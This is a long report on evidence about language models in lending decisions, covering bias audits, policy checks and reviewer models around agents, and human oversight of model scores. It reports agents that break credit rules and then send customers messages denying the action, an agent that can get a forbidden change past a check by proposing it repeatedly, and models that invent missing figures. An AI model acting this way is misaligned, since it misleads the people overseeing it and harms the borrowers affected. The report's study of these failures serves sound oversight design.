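An average can still hide bad approvals of individual applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for influences that models do not mention, describes a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584 who asks for $3,064. The model approved her application when it was written in flawless English, citing her low debts and stable profession. It rejected a version with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, saying the credit score was too low. Neither explanation mentioned the writing. One pair of applications cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can justify approving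 an applicant despite a poor credit score.

Models can also make mistakes when information is missing. JurisTech (2026), a vendor of lending software, tested eight models on 45 multiple-choice questions, 30 of which had no correct answer. One sample question asks for the return on equity of a food stall without giving the owner's share of the business. A good response is that the information is insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave this response, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually made up plausible values and calculated an answer. Asking for truthful and honest answers raised Opus 4.7 from "bad" to "fair" on the vendor's scale and GPT-5.4 from "fair" to "very good", but Xiaomi's Mimo V2.5 Pro stayed at "very bad".

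JurisTech's test is weak evidence about lending. The company used no loan files, has not published the unanswerable questions, and had the models grade one another. It also reports that another company's benchmark ranked Mimo V2.5 Pro second best at avoiding invented answers. Even taken at face value, the results show only that some models invent missing information, not that they do so in the applicant's favour.

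In a case from Erste Bank, Voboril ran a language model on 11 real corporate loan applications. One application lacked covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep to during the loan. The model did not flag this because the file ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. An old payslip or a paid-off debt could cause the same confusion in a consumer's file. It is safer for the software to leave a doubtful field empty, so that the policy check treats it as missing.

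### Race, names and unequal scrutiny

A model can also treat equally qualified applicants differently. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using models available in April 2024 that are now outdated, though the study's design is still useful. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo one version at a time and asked it to recommend approval or denial and an interest rate. Everything else in the six versions was identical, so any average difference by race came from the applicant's stated race.

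GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants. At a credit score of 654, the estimated gap was 13.3 points. To put the average gap in perspective, the researchers compared it with the effect of the credit score. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap was worth about

8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 credit-score points

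The average across the models tested was about 52 points. Meta's two Llama 3 models had no significant approval gap, but only because they approved 99% to 100% of the applications, including those with the lowest scores. The real lenders had approved 92%.

Telling GPT-4 Turbo in the prompt to "use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

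Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, but other details can reveal it. When the researchers replaced the race label with names that most people associate with one race, the approval gap was 1.3 points. They also checked 1,000 loans that lenders had actually made and found no significant difference between Black and white borrowers in how often they fell behind. This makes the gap hard to defend as a judgement about risk, although the comparison could not include refused applicants.

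Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a model's confidence in approving applicants with low credit scores was higher for Black applicants than for white ones. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that such audits have given contradictory results even for the same models, and links this to differences in how researchers ask the question.

The newer *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent racial or gender bias in loan decisions by Claude Haiku or Llama 3.1 8B. It gave each of 12 loan applications six names, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The result held under all five sets of instructions, which ranged from a direct answer to a simulated debate. With only 12 applications, the test could easily have missed a small bias. Despite the benchmark's name, the models did not act through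 other software, so the test does not show how a working agent would behave. In hiring, where the researchers had more profiles, four tests found small differences, and names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four.

Morla and colleagues also corrected a statistical error that a lender could easily make in its own audit. In an earlier draft, they compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six names with the difference between two runs on the same application. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the difference between two. For normally distributed noise, it is 2.25 times as wide on average, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent bias. A fair comparison would use the range of six runs on one unchanged application.

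Applicants can also be treated unequally during review even when approval rates are equal. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had committees of language models review job candidates and recorded every assessment, request for investigation and vote. Candidates with a career gap attracted more suspicion and more sceptical investigation, even though final hiring rates differed little. The study did not cover lending, where extra scrutiny could take the form of requests for more documents.

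In MortarBench, Toles and colleagues added deposits from people with various names and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged 16% of deposits from people with English names and 74% from people with non-English names. Four models flagged every deposit whose sender's name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. The confidence filter reduced the average gap from 58 to 33 percentage points. If a lender asks for proof of the source of every flagged deposit, applicants whose relatives have non-English names would face more paperwork for the same amount of money.

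### Which errors a threshold would catch

A minimum credit score of 600 and a maximum debt-to-income ratio of 45% would stop some of these errors but not others. The table assumes that the score comes from a credit bureau and that the language model supplies the income and debts.

| Error by the language model | Minimum score of 600 | Maximum ratio of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a score of 584 because the application is well written | catches it | misses it if debts are low |
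| Treats a very high debt ratio as a good sign | misses it if the score is good | catches it |
| Leaves out a debt payment or invents an income | misses it if the score is good | may miss it |
| Ranks applicants badly among those who pass both rules | misses it | misses it |
| Refuses a qualified applicant because of race | misses it | misses it |

The rules work best when the model has the right facts but gives them the wrong weight. The well-written and poorly written applications both fail because their credit score is 584, whatever reasons the model gives.

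The ratio rule is less reliable because it depends on what the model found in the applicant's documents. If the model misses a debt, an applicant who should fail can come in under the limit, as happened with the misread income of $4,050. Taking the debts from the credit file would correct the omission, provided the other lender reports to the bureau.

Neither rule helps a qualified applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, because the policy check tests only proposed approvals. Every application in the audit by Bowen and colleagues had a credit score of at least 640, so the minimum of 600 would not have changed any recommendation. A lender has to look for such refusals, for example by changing the names on a sample of applications, running each version several times and comparing the decisions.

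## Tests of rule checks placed around a model

A minimum credit score stops a bad approval only if the lender applies it correctly every time. Ordinary code can do that, or the lender can give the policy to a language model to apply. Researchers have compared such arrangements on tasks involving interviews, customer service, invoices and insurance applications. Only one test in this section used real loan files, and it concerned corporate lending.

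### How much policy a model can apply by itself

Handschuh and colleagues ran synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions in two ways. In one, a model held the conversation and applied all the rules. In the other, fixed rules determined each question and the final decision, while models only phrased the questions and judged whether the answers resolved them. The rule-based version reached the correct decision in all 770 runs. The model alone was correct in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96, and 45 of its 50 errors were unsafe. For a lender, the closest equivalent of an unsafe error is approving an applicant who fails the policy.

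In shorter interviews, of up to 48 questions, the model alone got at least 58 of 60 right, which was not measurably worse than 60 of 60 with the rules in charge. The disputed applicant faces only two rules, so these results give no reason to expect a capable model to misapply them. But sixty runs are too few to detect a small error rate. If the true rate were 2 in 60, a platform that decides 6,000 loans a day would get 200 wrong.

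The model also had to be strong and reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, it made the correct decision in 10 of 30 conversations on its own and in all 30 under the rules.

In simulated telephone triage, the model alone was at first more accurate, getting 274 of 280 runs right against 243 with the rules in charge. All 37 errors in the rule-led version came from one fault in how the judging model assessed callers' answers. The rules had worked correctly on wrong inputs, as they would if a loan applicant's income were misread. After the researchers found the fault in the recorded verdicts and corrected it in one place, the rule-led version got 278 of 280 right. They had already seen those callers, so a fairer test is its result on new ones, 199 of 200, which is about level with the model alone.

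Rules also did not help with some documents. On an easy review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs, at less than half the cost and in a third of the time of the system with rules. A small model extracted 45% of values correctly with rules, compared with 60% without them, because a strict quotation-matching rule rejected correct values.

Exceptions can be harder for a model than a long list of rules. Fannie Mae's 36% limit on the debt-to-income ratio, which rises to 45% for some borrowers, has one level of exception. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested three levels with an invented law on spacecraft crews, under which crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless.

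In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 such cases right. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. In every error, the model refused someone who qualified. A prompt written to fix this cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

By April, most of the errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. A lender's test results can therefore go out of date without warning. A rule in code changes only when someone edits it. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine, which scored perfectly on their 225 cases because it executes encoded rules.

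### The same agent with and without a check

In the intake interviews, the rules controlled the whole conversation, whereas a policy check only tests a finished proposal. Handschuh and colleagues say they have no measurement that isolates this design.

The closest test is in *Think Before You Act* (2026), which studied customer-service agents rather than lenders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 handled 50 airline tasks, such as changing or cancelling bookings. Before each change to a record, code checked facts in the airline's data, such as dates and amounts, and a second model answered yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer had asked for the cancellation. When the check found a violation, the agent received the reason and could revise its proposed change.

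| Check before each change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, without being tested | 50% |
| Second model's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and second model | 72% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. These figures come from a single run in which each task was worth two percentage points, so the gap between 68% and 72% could be due to chance.

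Other models benefited less. With the check, the number of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. For one of the four, gpt-oss-120b, sending back changes at random helped as much as the real check, which suggests the benefit came from having a second chance. All eight models tested on telecom support tasks improved, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

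This check also can't guarantee that every change follows the policy. After two rejections, the software carries out the agent's next proposal without testing it, so an agent that keeps proposing forbidden changes can get one through. Even a stricter version would miss some mistakes. In a sample of 101 incorrect changes, 42 failed none of the policy questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer wanted. Similarly, a loan agent could book $20,000 for someone who asked for $2,000 and still satisfy every lending rule.

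Handschuh and colleagues report results for an invoice-payment agent in which either the code or the model could stop a payment. They took the figures from a hackathon entry and did not rerun it. The test used 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should not have paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, and the code checks alone let 89 through. When both had to approve a payment, the agent paid none of the 300 but held up seven of the 200 legitimate invoices.

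An earlier blind test, run before the developers added some of the checks, gave worse results. Of 600 invoices that the agent should not have paid, the model paid 337 when used alone, the code paid 174 when used alone, and the two combined paid 29. About 98 would have passed both if their mistakes had been independent, which suggests that they tended to miss different invoices. This supports letting a model stop a loan that passes the rule checks, but never letting it waive a rule.

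### A language model as the checker

In the Erste Bank prototype, a language model both extracts and applies the rules. Voboril had Claude Opus 4.8 test 11 real corporate applications against 36 rules, which produced 396 verdicts. The model classed 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions and 38 as non-compliant. It marked 25 as missing information and two as needing manual review.

The model correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew of in these files. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 96%.

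In one of the two misses, the model identified an exception but returned "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. A person who read the explanation would still learn of the exception, but software that read only the verdict would treat the loan as having none and might release it without the required approval. The other miss was the application without covenants, where the model mistook a list from an earlier loan for the new loan's covenants. Code that checked the new loan's covenant field would have found it empty, unless whoever filled it in had made the same mistake.

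The model also found problems overlooked in earlier reviews, including missing collateral. In one case, it classified a company as too small to need a full environmental and social questionnaire, then correctly reported that the shorter form required instead was missing.

The model also tended to flag too much. Voboril did not count the false alarms, because sorting them from real findings would have taken experts a lot of time. The model gave 106 verdicts other than "compliant", almost ten per application, although several may concern the same problem. All 11 files contained known exceptions, so the test cannot measure how often the model would flag a clean one.

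Rule extraction was mostly consistent across five runs on the same policy, each of which produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 different rules found, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The other four appeared in only some runs, so a lender that extracted its rules afresh for each loan could hold two applicants to slightly different policies. The prototype avoids this by reusing one list of rules.

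The earlier guarantee depends on code that correctly identifies 58% as above 45% on every run. A language model may nearly always do the same, but each verdict is a new prediction, and there is no proof that the next one will be correct. It may also err on the same cases as the model it checks.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four models serve customers of a simulated bank, with and without a second copy of the same model reviewing each action and message. The reviewer reduced the share of conversations with a rule violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the models did not refuse more permitted requests.

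The reviewer did not help with a rule that lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The models handled 66.7% of these cases correctly with or without the reviewer. On the simulated date of 26 October, a customer who had signed on 12 October could still withdraw, but one who had signed on 11 October could not. Ordinary code can count these days exactly, but Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same counting error as the model it was reviewing.

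In 26% of the violations, the model took an action and then sent the customer a message denying it. An auditor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A lender that tests a policy check should therefore compare the proposals with the payment records rather than rely on the model's messages.

### Underwriting tests from insurance

Lenders and insurers use the term "straight-through underwriting" for deciding an application without human involvement. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested it on small-business insurance. They created 635 synthetic applications and a 143-page guidebook of rules, and compared three systems that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first was a single model, the second also retrieved relevant passages from the guidebook, and the third divided the work among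 three agents, which looked for missing facts, combined figures and reviewed the decision.

| Application | Single model | With retrieval | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| States one violation outright | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining several facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that other data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
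| Lacks a fact that no source supplies | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The three agents did best overall, and their largest gain was on applications that nobody could decide from the available data. The correct answer there was to refer the case to a person. The single model wrongly approved or refused 55 of these 127 applications, while the three agents did so for 20. Unlike the single model, the agents could look up outside data, but that cannot explain this gain because no source held the missing fact.

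This result probably carries over to credit, since loan files also lack facts and a model may also guess. All three systems used language models to apply the rules, and the three agents did poorly even on plain violations, giving the wrong answer on 23 of the 127 applications that stated one outright. Some of those answers may have been referrals, which do less harm than approvals. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because the applications were synthetic and a decision counted as correct if it matched the guidebook. Richardson and colleagues did not measure insurance claims or loan repayments.

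In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) used fixed code to enforce the most serious rules in a prototype for commercial insurance. One submission came from a courier company whose main driver had three major violations in three years. The limit was one, so the code referred the case to a person, as it does whatever the confidence score. Breaking a less serious rule only lowers the confidence score, but a score below 0.80 also leads to referral.

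Across 20 synthetic scenarios, the code enforced every serious rule correctly, but the whole system decided only 14 correctly. Most errors involved softer rules that a language model judged. Singh and Bhowmick note that a serious rule can still give the wrong result if the model extracts the wrong figure from the submission. Tests on bank statements showed the same weakness.

### The missing experiment

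These tests measured only whether a system applied a policy correctly, and none tracked whether borrowers repaid their loans. To find out whether a policy check improves lending, a lender would have to run the same stream of applications with and without it, and wait to see who repaid.

To test a rule check, the lender could run it on every approval the model proposes but enforce it for only a random half of those that fail. Proposals that pass are treated the same with or without enforcement, so only the failures need comparing. If the check refuses loans outright, the lender earns and loses nothing on the enforced half, and only has to compare the default rate in the other half with the break-even rate. If the check refers loans to reviewers, the lender also has to track the ones they approve.

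The number of loans needed depends on how far the true default rate is from break-even, which is 11.8% with the earlier costs. If 25% of borrowers who fail the rules would default, about 60 such loans would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 15% would default, the lender would need about 830 loans. A platform that makes 6,000 loans a day could issue either number within about a week if 4% of its proposals failed the rules, as in the earlier example.

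At a 25% default rate, the lender would lose about $108,000 on the 60 loans of $20,000, and 15 borrowers would default on loans that the check would have stopped. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but people may repay $2,000 more reliably than $20,000, so the results might not apply to the loans that the lender wants to make.

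## Experiments with people who review a model's recommendations

Referring a failed application to a person is useful only if that person can tell good loans from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a model's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. If the disputed applicant's score of 0.97 came from a misread payslip, a reviewer who approves the loan because of that score is over-relying on the model. If the model had instead found a real pay rise, a reviewer who ignores the score is under-relying on it.

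### Loan specialists with and without a risk score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided 50 applications, approving a loan if they expected the borrower to repay it on time. The applications were real ones made to the lender Home Credit, but the specialists saw only the size of the loan and its payments, the applicant's age, income and time in the job, and three credit scores. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, and they paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision.

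Every specialist worked under five conditions, in random order, with ten applications in each. In one, they had no AI. In another, they saw a model's raw score for the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether that score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

The specialists were right 74% of the time with the threshold of 50, 70% with the raw score and 68% with no AI. They were right 69% of the time with the threshold of 30 and 67% with the threshold of 70. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model would have been right 82% of the time. With the threshold of 50, specialists took 42.6 seconds per application, about 7% less than with the raw score.

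The advantage over the raw score is not very robust. It shrank from four points to three when the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. It was no longer statistically significant when they analyzed only the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two-thirds of the total.

The paper's breakdown of errors, which leaves out about a fifth of the decisions made with AI help, shows where the improvement came from:

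| What the specialist saw | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44% | 26% |
| Raw score | 44% | 23% |
| Above or below 50 | 41% | 17% |

The simple signal mainly helped the specialists avoid refusing good borrowers. They still approved more than two in five of the loans that went bad, whatever they were shown. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that lenders often train staff to focus more on recognising strong applicants than on finding weak ones.

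The results for applications that the model scored at 67 or more are closest to the disputed case:

| What the specialist saw | Bad loans refused | Good loans refused |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26% | 22% |
| Raw score | 12% | 13% |
| Above or below 50 | 19% | 13% |

Specialists who saw a high raw score refused bad loans no more often than good ones. Specialists who worked without the AI refused twice as large a share of the bad loans, but largely because they refused more applications of both kinds. The percentages for bad loans are rough, since each is based on only about 90 to 120 decisions.

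The model had every fact in the specialists' simplified file and more. The specialists could not call an employer or ask for a document, so the experiment shows how well people use a model's advice, but not what they could add by finding new facts.

### Why less information helped

Specialists formed an impression of each application and combined it with the model's score. The model already had all the same facts, so the best strategy was to ignore that impression and approve whenever the score was above 50. The specialists gave their impressions too much weight.

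Suppose an applicant scores 55 and the specialist has a slightly unfavourable impression. The raw score looks like weak support, so the specialist refuses. The message "above 50" could mean 55 or 95, so it looks like stronger support and the specialist approves. For scores from 34 to 66, accuracy was 58% with the raw score, 66% with the simple signal and 61% with no AI.

A raw score can also look more precise than it is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, two models placed the same applicant in different tenths of the ranking 73% of the time, although neither was more lenient overall.

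The threshold has to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under certain conditions, the best threshold is close to the score at which someone who knew only the score would start approving. In the experiment, that score was 50%, because correct approvals and correct refusals earned equal rewards. For the lender in the earlier example, it is 88.2%, the break-even repayment rate. A 50% threshold would encourage this lender's staff to approve many loans that lose money.

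The simple signal works by making reviewers follow the model more closely. That helps with ordinary borderline applications if the model is usually more accurate than the reviewer. It could do harm when a lender refers a case because the model's recommendation conflicts with the policy rules. If a misread payslip produced the 0.97, the message "above 88%" would push the reviewer towards the same mistake.

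### What reviewers did with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human reviewers correct a discriminatory model. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

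The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending task, each received 100 units, which grew to 300 through an investment, and could return any amount to the lender. They returned 108 on average. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The banker's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for a task of adding numbers.

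About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce the bias based on nationality. These results combine lending and hiring decisions.

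The same people also rejected a lot of useful advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. However, the models were trained on the same 528 applicants, so their advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants.

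Reviewers can therefore pass on a model's bias even if they often overrule it, because slight pushes in the same direction add up over many decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025), presenting the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. A lender needs to compare its reviewers' decisions across groups, not only the model's. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

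### How a displayed confidence score changes reliance

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people interpret an AI's confidence score when they have almost no other information. They showed 200 people moving dots in different colours, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The numbers of dots were equal, so only the confidence score could help people judge whether the AI was right. For one group the AI was overconfident, and was more likely to be right than wrong only when its confidence was above about 75%. This group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten.

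Li and Steyvers describe how a person interprets a score with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the stated confidence, v is the chance the person gives the AI of being right, b is general trust and w is sensitivity to the score. The average starting values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A stated confidence of 0.97 then gives v = 0.95. An average newcomer would take the disputed applicant's score almost literally, although people varied widely.

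The participants learned to discount the scores because they found out after every round whether the AI had been right. Loan reviewers don't get feedback that quickly. A lender could partly make up for this by training reviewers on 50 finished loans and revealing each outcome immediately. Some reviewers might still not learn. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

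A high score can also make reviewers more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI stated high certainty. Explanations of the AI's advice did not affect their confidence.

Reviewers may do better when they see only the model's evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human checkers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them the model's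 search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the model too much.

Showing evidence helped less as the checkers gained practice, and the versions that revealed the model's opinion became harmful. A lender would therefore have to repeat such a test as its staff gained experience.

Referring only low-confidence cases to a person also misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. The reported accuracies imply that the fact-checking model made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences with confidence above 0.62, which no person reviewed. A lender that referred only low-confidence approvals would likewise miss the disputed application.

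*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar over-reliance on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern. A lender could similarly ask a reviewer to work out the applicant's monthly salary from the documents before asking whether to approve the loan.

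People can err more often by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer, but this rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. A reviewer could therefore be less likely to catch a model's mistake when a second model makes the same one.

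### What a person can add

In a field experiment on loan applications, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) found that people and an algorithm working together made better decisions than either did alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the improvement came from a few cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the rationale could notice when the factors it highlighted contradicted one another. They did not disagree much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree.

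Like the loan specialists, the evaluators improved mainly by rejecting fewer qualified borrowers, and they did not approve significantly more risky ones. This is stronger evidence for having people review a model's refusals than for relying on them to stop bad approvals.

More information can help reviewers. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made better approval decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the model's explanations. This does not necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Hoong's result for the simple signal, because they removed detail from the model's score but left the application unchanged. A reviewer may benefit from more facts about the borrower but not from a more detailed score.

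People probably contribute most when they know something the model doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. *Second Opinions* offers some support from credit, reporting that human reviewers' changes to interest rates at LendingClub helped predict defaults even after accounting for the model's own prediction.

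### What to show first and how many cases to send

Reviewers rely on a model most when they are unsure of their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that 27 people taking a reasoning test switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. A loan reviewer should therefore examine the documents and record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. The loan-approval experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this order, and earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that it can reduce over-reliance.

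Showing reviewers the application before the AI's signal may not be enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no significant difference between the two orders, although only about 10% of their cases put the signal first. The evidence for withholding the verdict and the confidence score is stronger, so a lender could show the reviewer the failed rules and the source documents, and keep the 0.97 confidence score in the log.

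How many cases a reviewer can handle depends on what the review involves. If 4% of the proposals on a platform that makes 6,000 loans a day failed the rules, reviewers would receive 240 cases a day. At the 42.6 seconds per case that Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists took, that is less than three hours of work, but those specialists only read a short summary. They also had no time limit, so their speed is weak evidence of how people perform under time pressure. The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence, completed about 25 cases an hour, so 240 cases would take nearly ten hours at their rate. If contacting an employer and checking documents took 30 minutes per case, the lender would need 120 hours of work a day, or 15 full-time reviewers.

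Sending every approval to a person would also make it harder for reviewers to stay alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua theorized that people have less reason to try as the AI improves, so a better model can lead to worse joint decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, a reviewer who read them all would find three bad loans in every 100, while one who read only the 40 that failed the rules would find 25 in every 100.

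### When review is better than refusal

A reviewer has to separate good applicants from bad ones well enough to cover the cost of the mistakes. Let p be the probability that a referred applicant would default, g the share of good applicants the reviewer approves, and b the share of bad ones. On a $20,000 loan, the expected profit per referred application, before paying the reviewer, is

(1 − p) × g × $1,600 − p × b × $12,000

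Refusing everyone earns zero, so review is better only if

g / b > 7.5 × p / (1 − p)

At a 25% probability of default, the reviewer must approve good applicants at least 2.5 times as often as bad ones for the lender to break even. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists approved good applicants 1.7 times as often as bad ones with no AI, 1.8 times with the raw score and 2.0 times with the simple signal. At those rates, the lender would lose about $17,600 on the 40 referred applications with no AI and about $10,000 with the simple signal. Approving all 40 would lose $72,000, so the reviewers would prevent most of that loss. However, the lender would lose nothing if it refused all 40.

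Those specialists had no reason to be as strict as this lender needs, because the experiment gave both kinds of mistake equal weight. They also couldn't gather new evidence. If only 15% of the referred applicants would default, the required ratio would fall to 1.3, which the specialists exceeded in all three conditions. A lender can estimate the ratio for its own staff by mixing finished loans into their queue, as long as the files don't reveal how those loans turned out.

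## Evidence from lenders in operation

Lenders' records show what happened when real money was at stake, whereas participants in an experiment risk only a few cents on a wrong answer. The records cover only the loans that lenders granted. They suggest that software outperforms human underwriters in ordinary times, but they contain very little about loans that broke a lender's policy rules.

### Software and people on the same applications

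Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 the lender introduced an automated underwriting system and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. Each application was randomly assigned to one or the other with equal probability. The experiment covered about two million applications, which led to 140,000 loans.

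The software's loans earned a profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower, which implies that about 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The software's loans also had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from the higher rates.

The software's advantage over the underwriters was largest among borrowers who resembled the disputed applicant. Its profit was 4.1 percentage points higher than theirs in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. It was 3.6 points higher in the quarter with the highest debt-to-income ratios, compared with 1.3 in the quarter with the lowest. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed about equally well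 on simple, low-risk loans. These results are the strongest evidence for trusting an automated approval over an underwriter's doubts about a weak application.

Random assignment made the two streams of applications alike, but the resulting loans could still differ. The software and the underwriters each chose whom to approve and at what rate, and competed with other lenders for each loan. The comparison therefore covers the whole process of selecting, pricing and winning loans. It measures profit per loan, so it does not show whether the software or the underwriters earned more in total. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate future defaults and payments for loans still running. The profit gap was 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans they could follow for the full term.

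Some of the gap may reflect the underwriters' incentives. The lender capped loans to high-risk borrowers at 125% of the car's value, unless someone granted an exception and charged a higher rate. Underwriters gave many risky borrowers loans just below that limit, where they could offer a competitive rate and win the loan. In this group, the software's loans defaulted about eight percentage points less often after three years, and its profit advantage grew to 7.5 points. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the paper also titled *Rise of the Machines*, asked how much of the software's success came from better incentives and how much from better use of information. If incentives matter most, a lender could close some of the gap by changing how it rewards underwriters.

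Einav, Jenkins and Levin found a similar gain from a simpler tool in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009). They estimated that credit scoring raised a large car lender's profit by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers, and the rest from offering more generous loans to safer ones.

### Approving people with low credit scores

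A model may also find good borrowers whom a credit score misses. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) examined 770,523 loans made through Upstart between 2014 and early 2021. Upstart supplied the data and employs Carmichael, but an agreement was meant to protect the researchers' independence. Besides the usual credit data, Upstart's model uses facts such as the applicant's education, type of job and the device used to apply.

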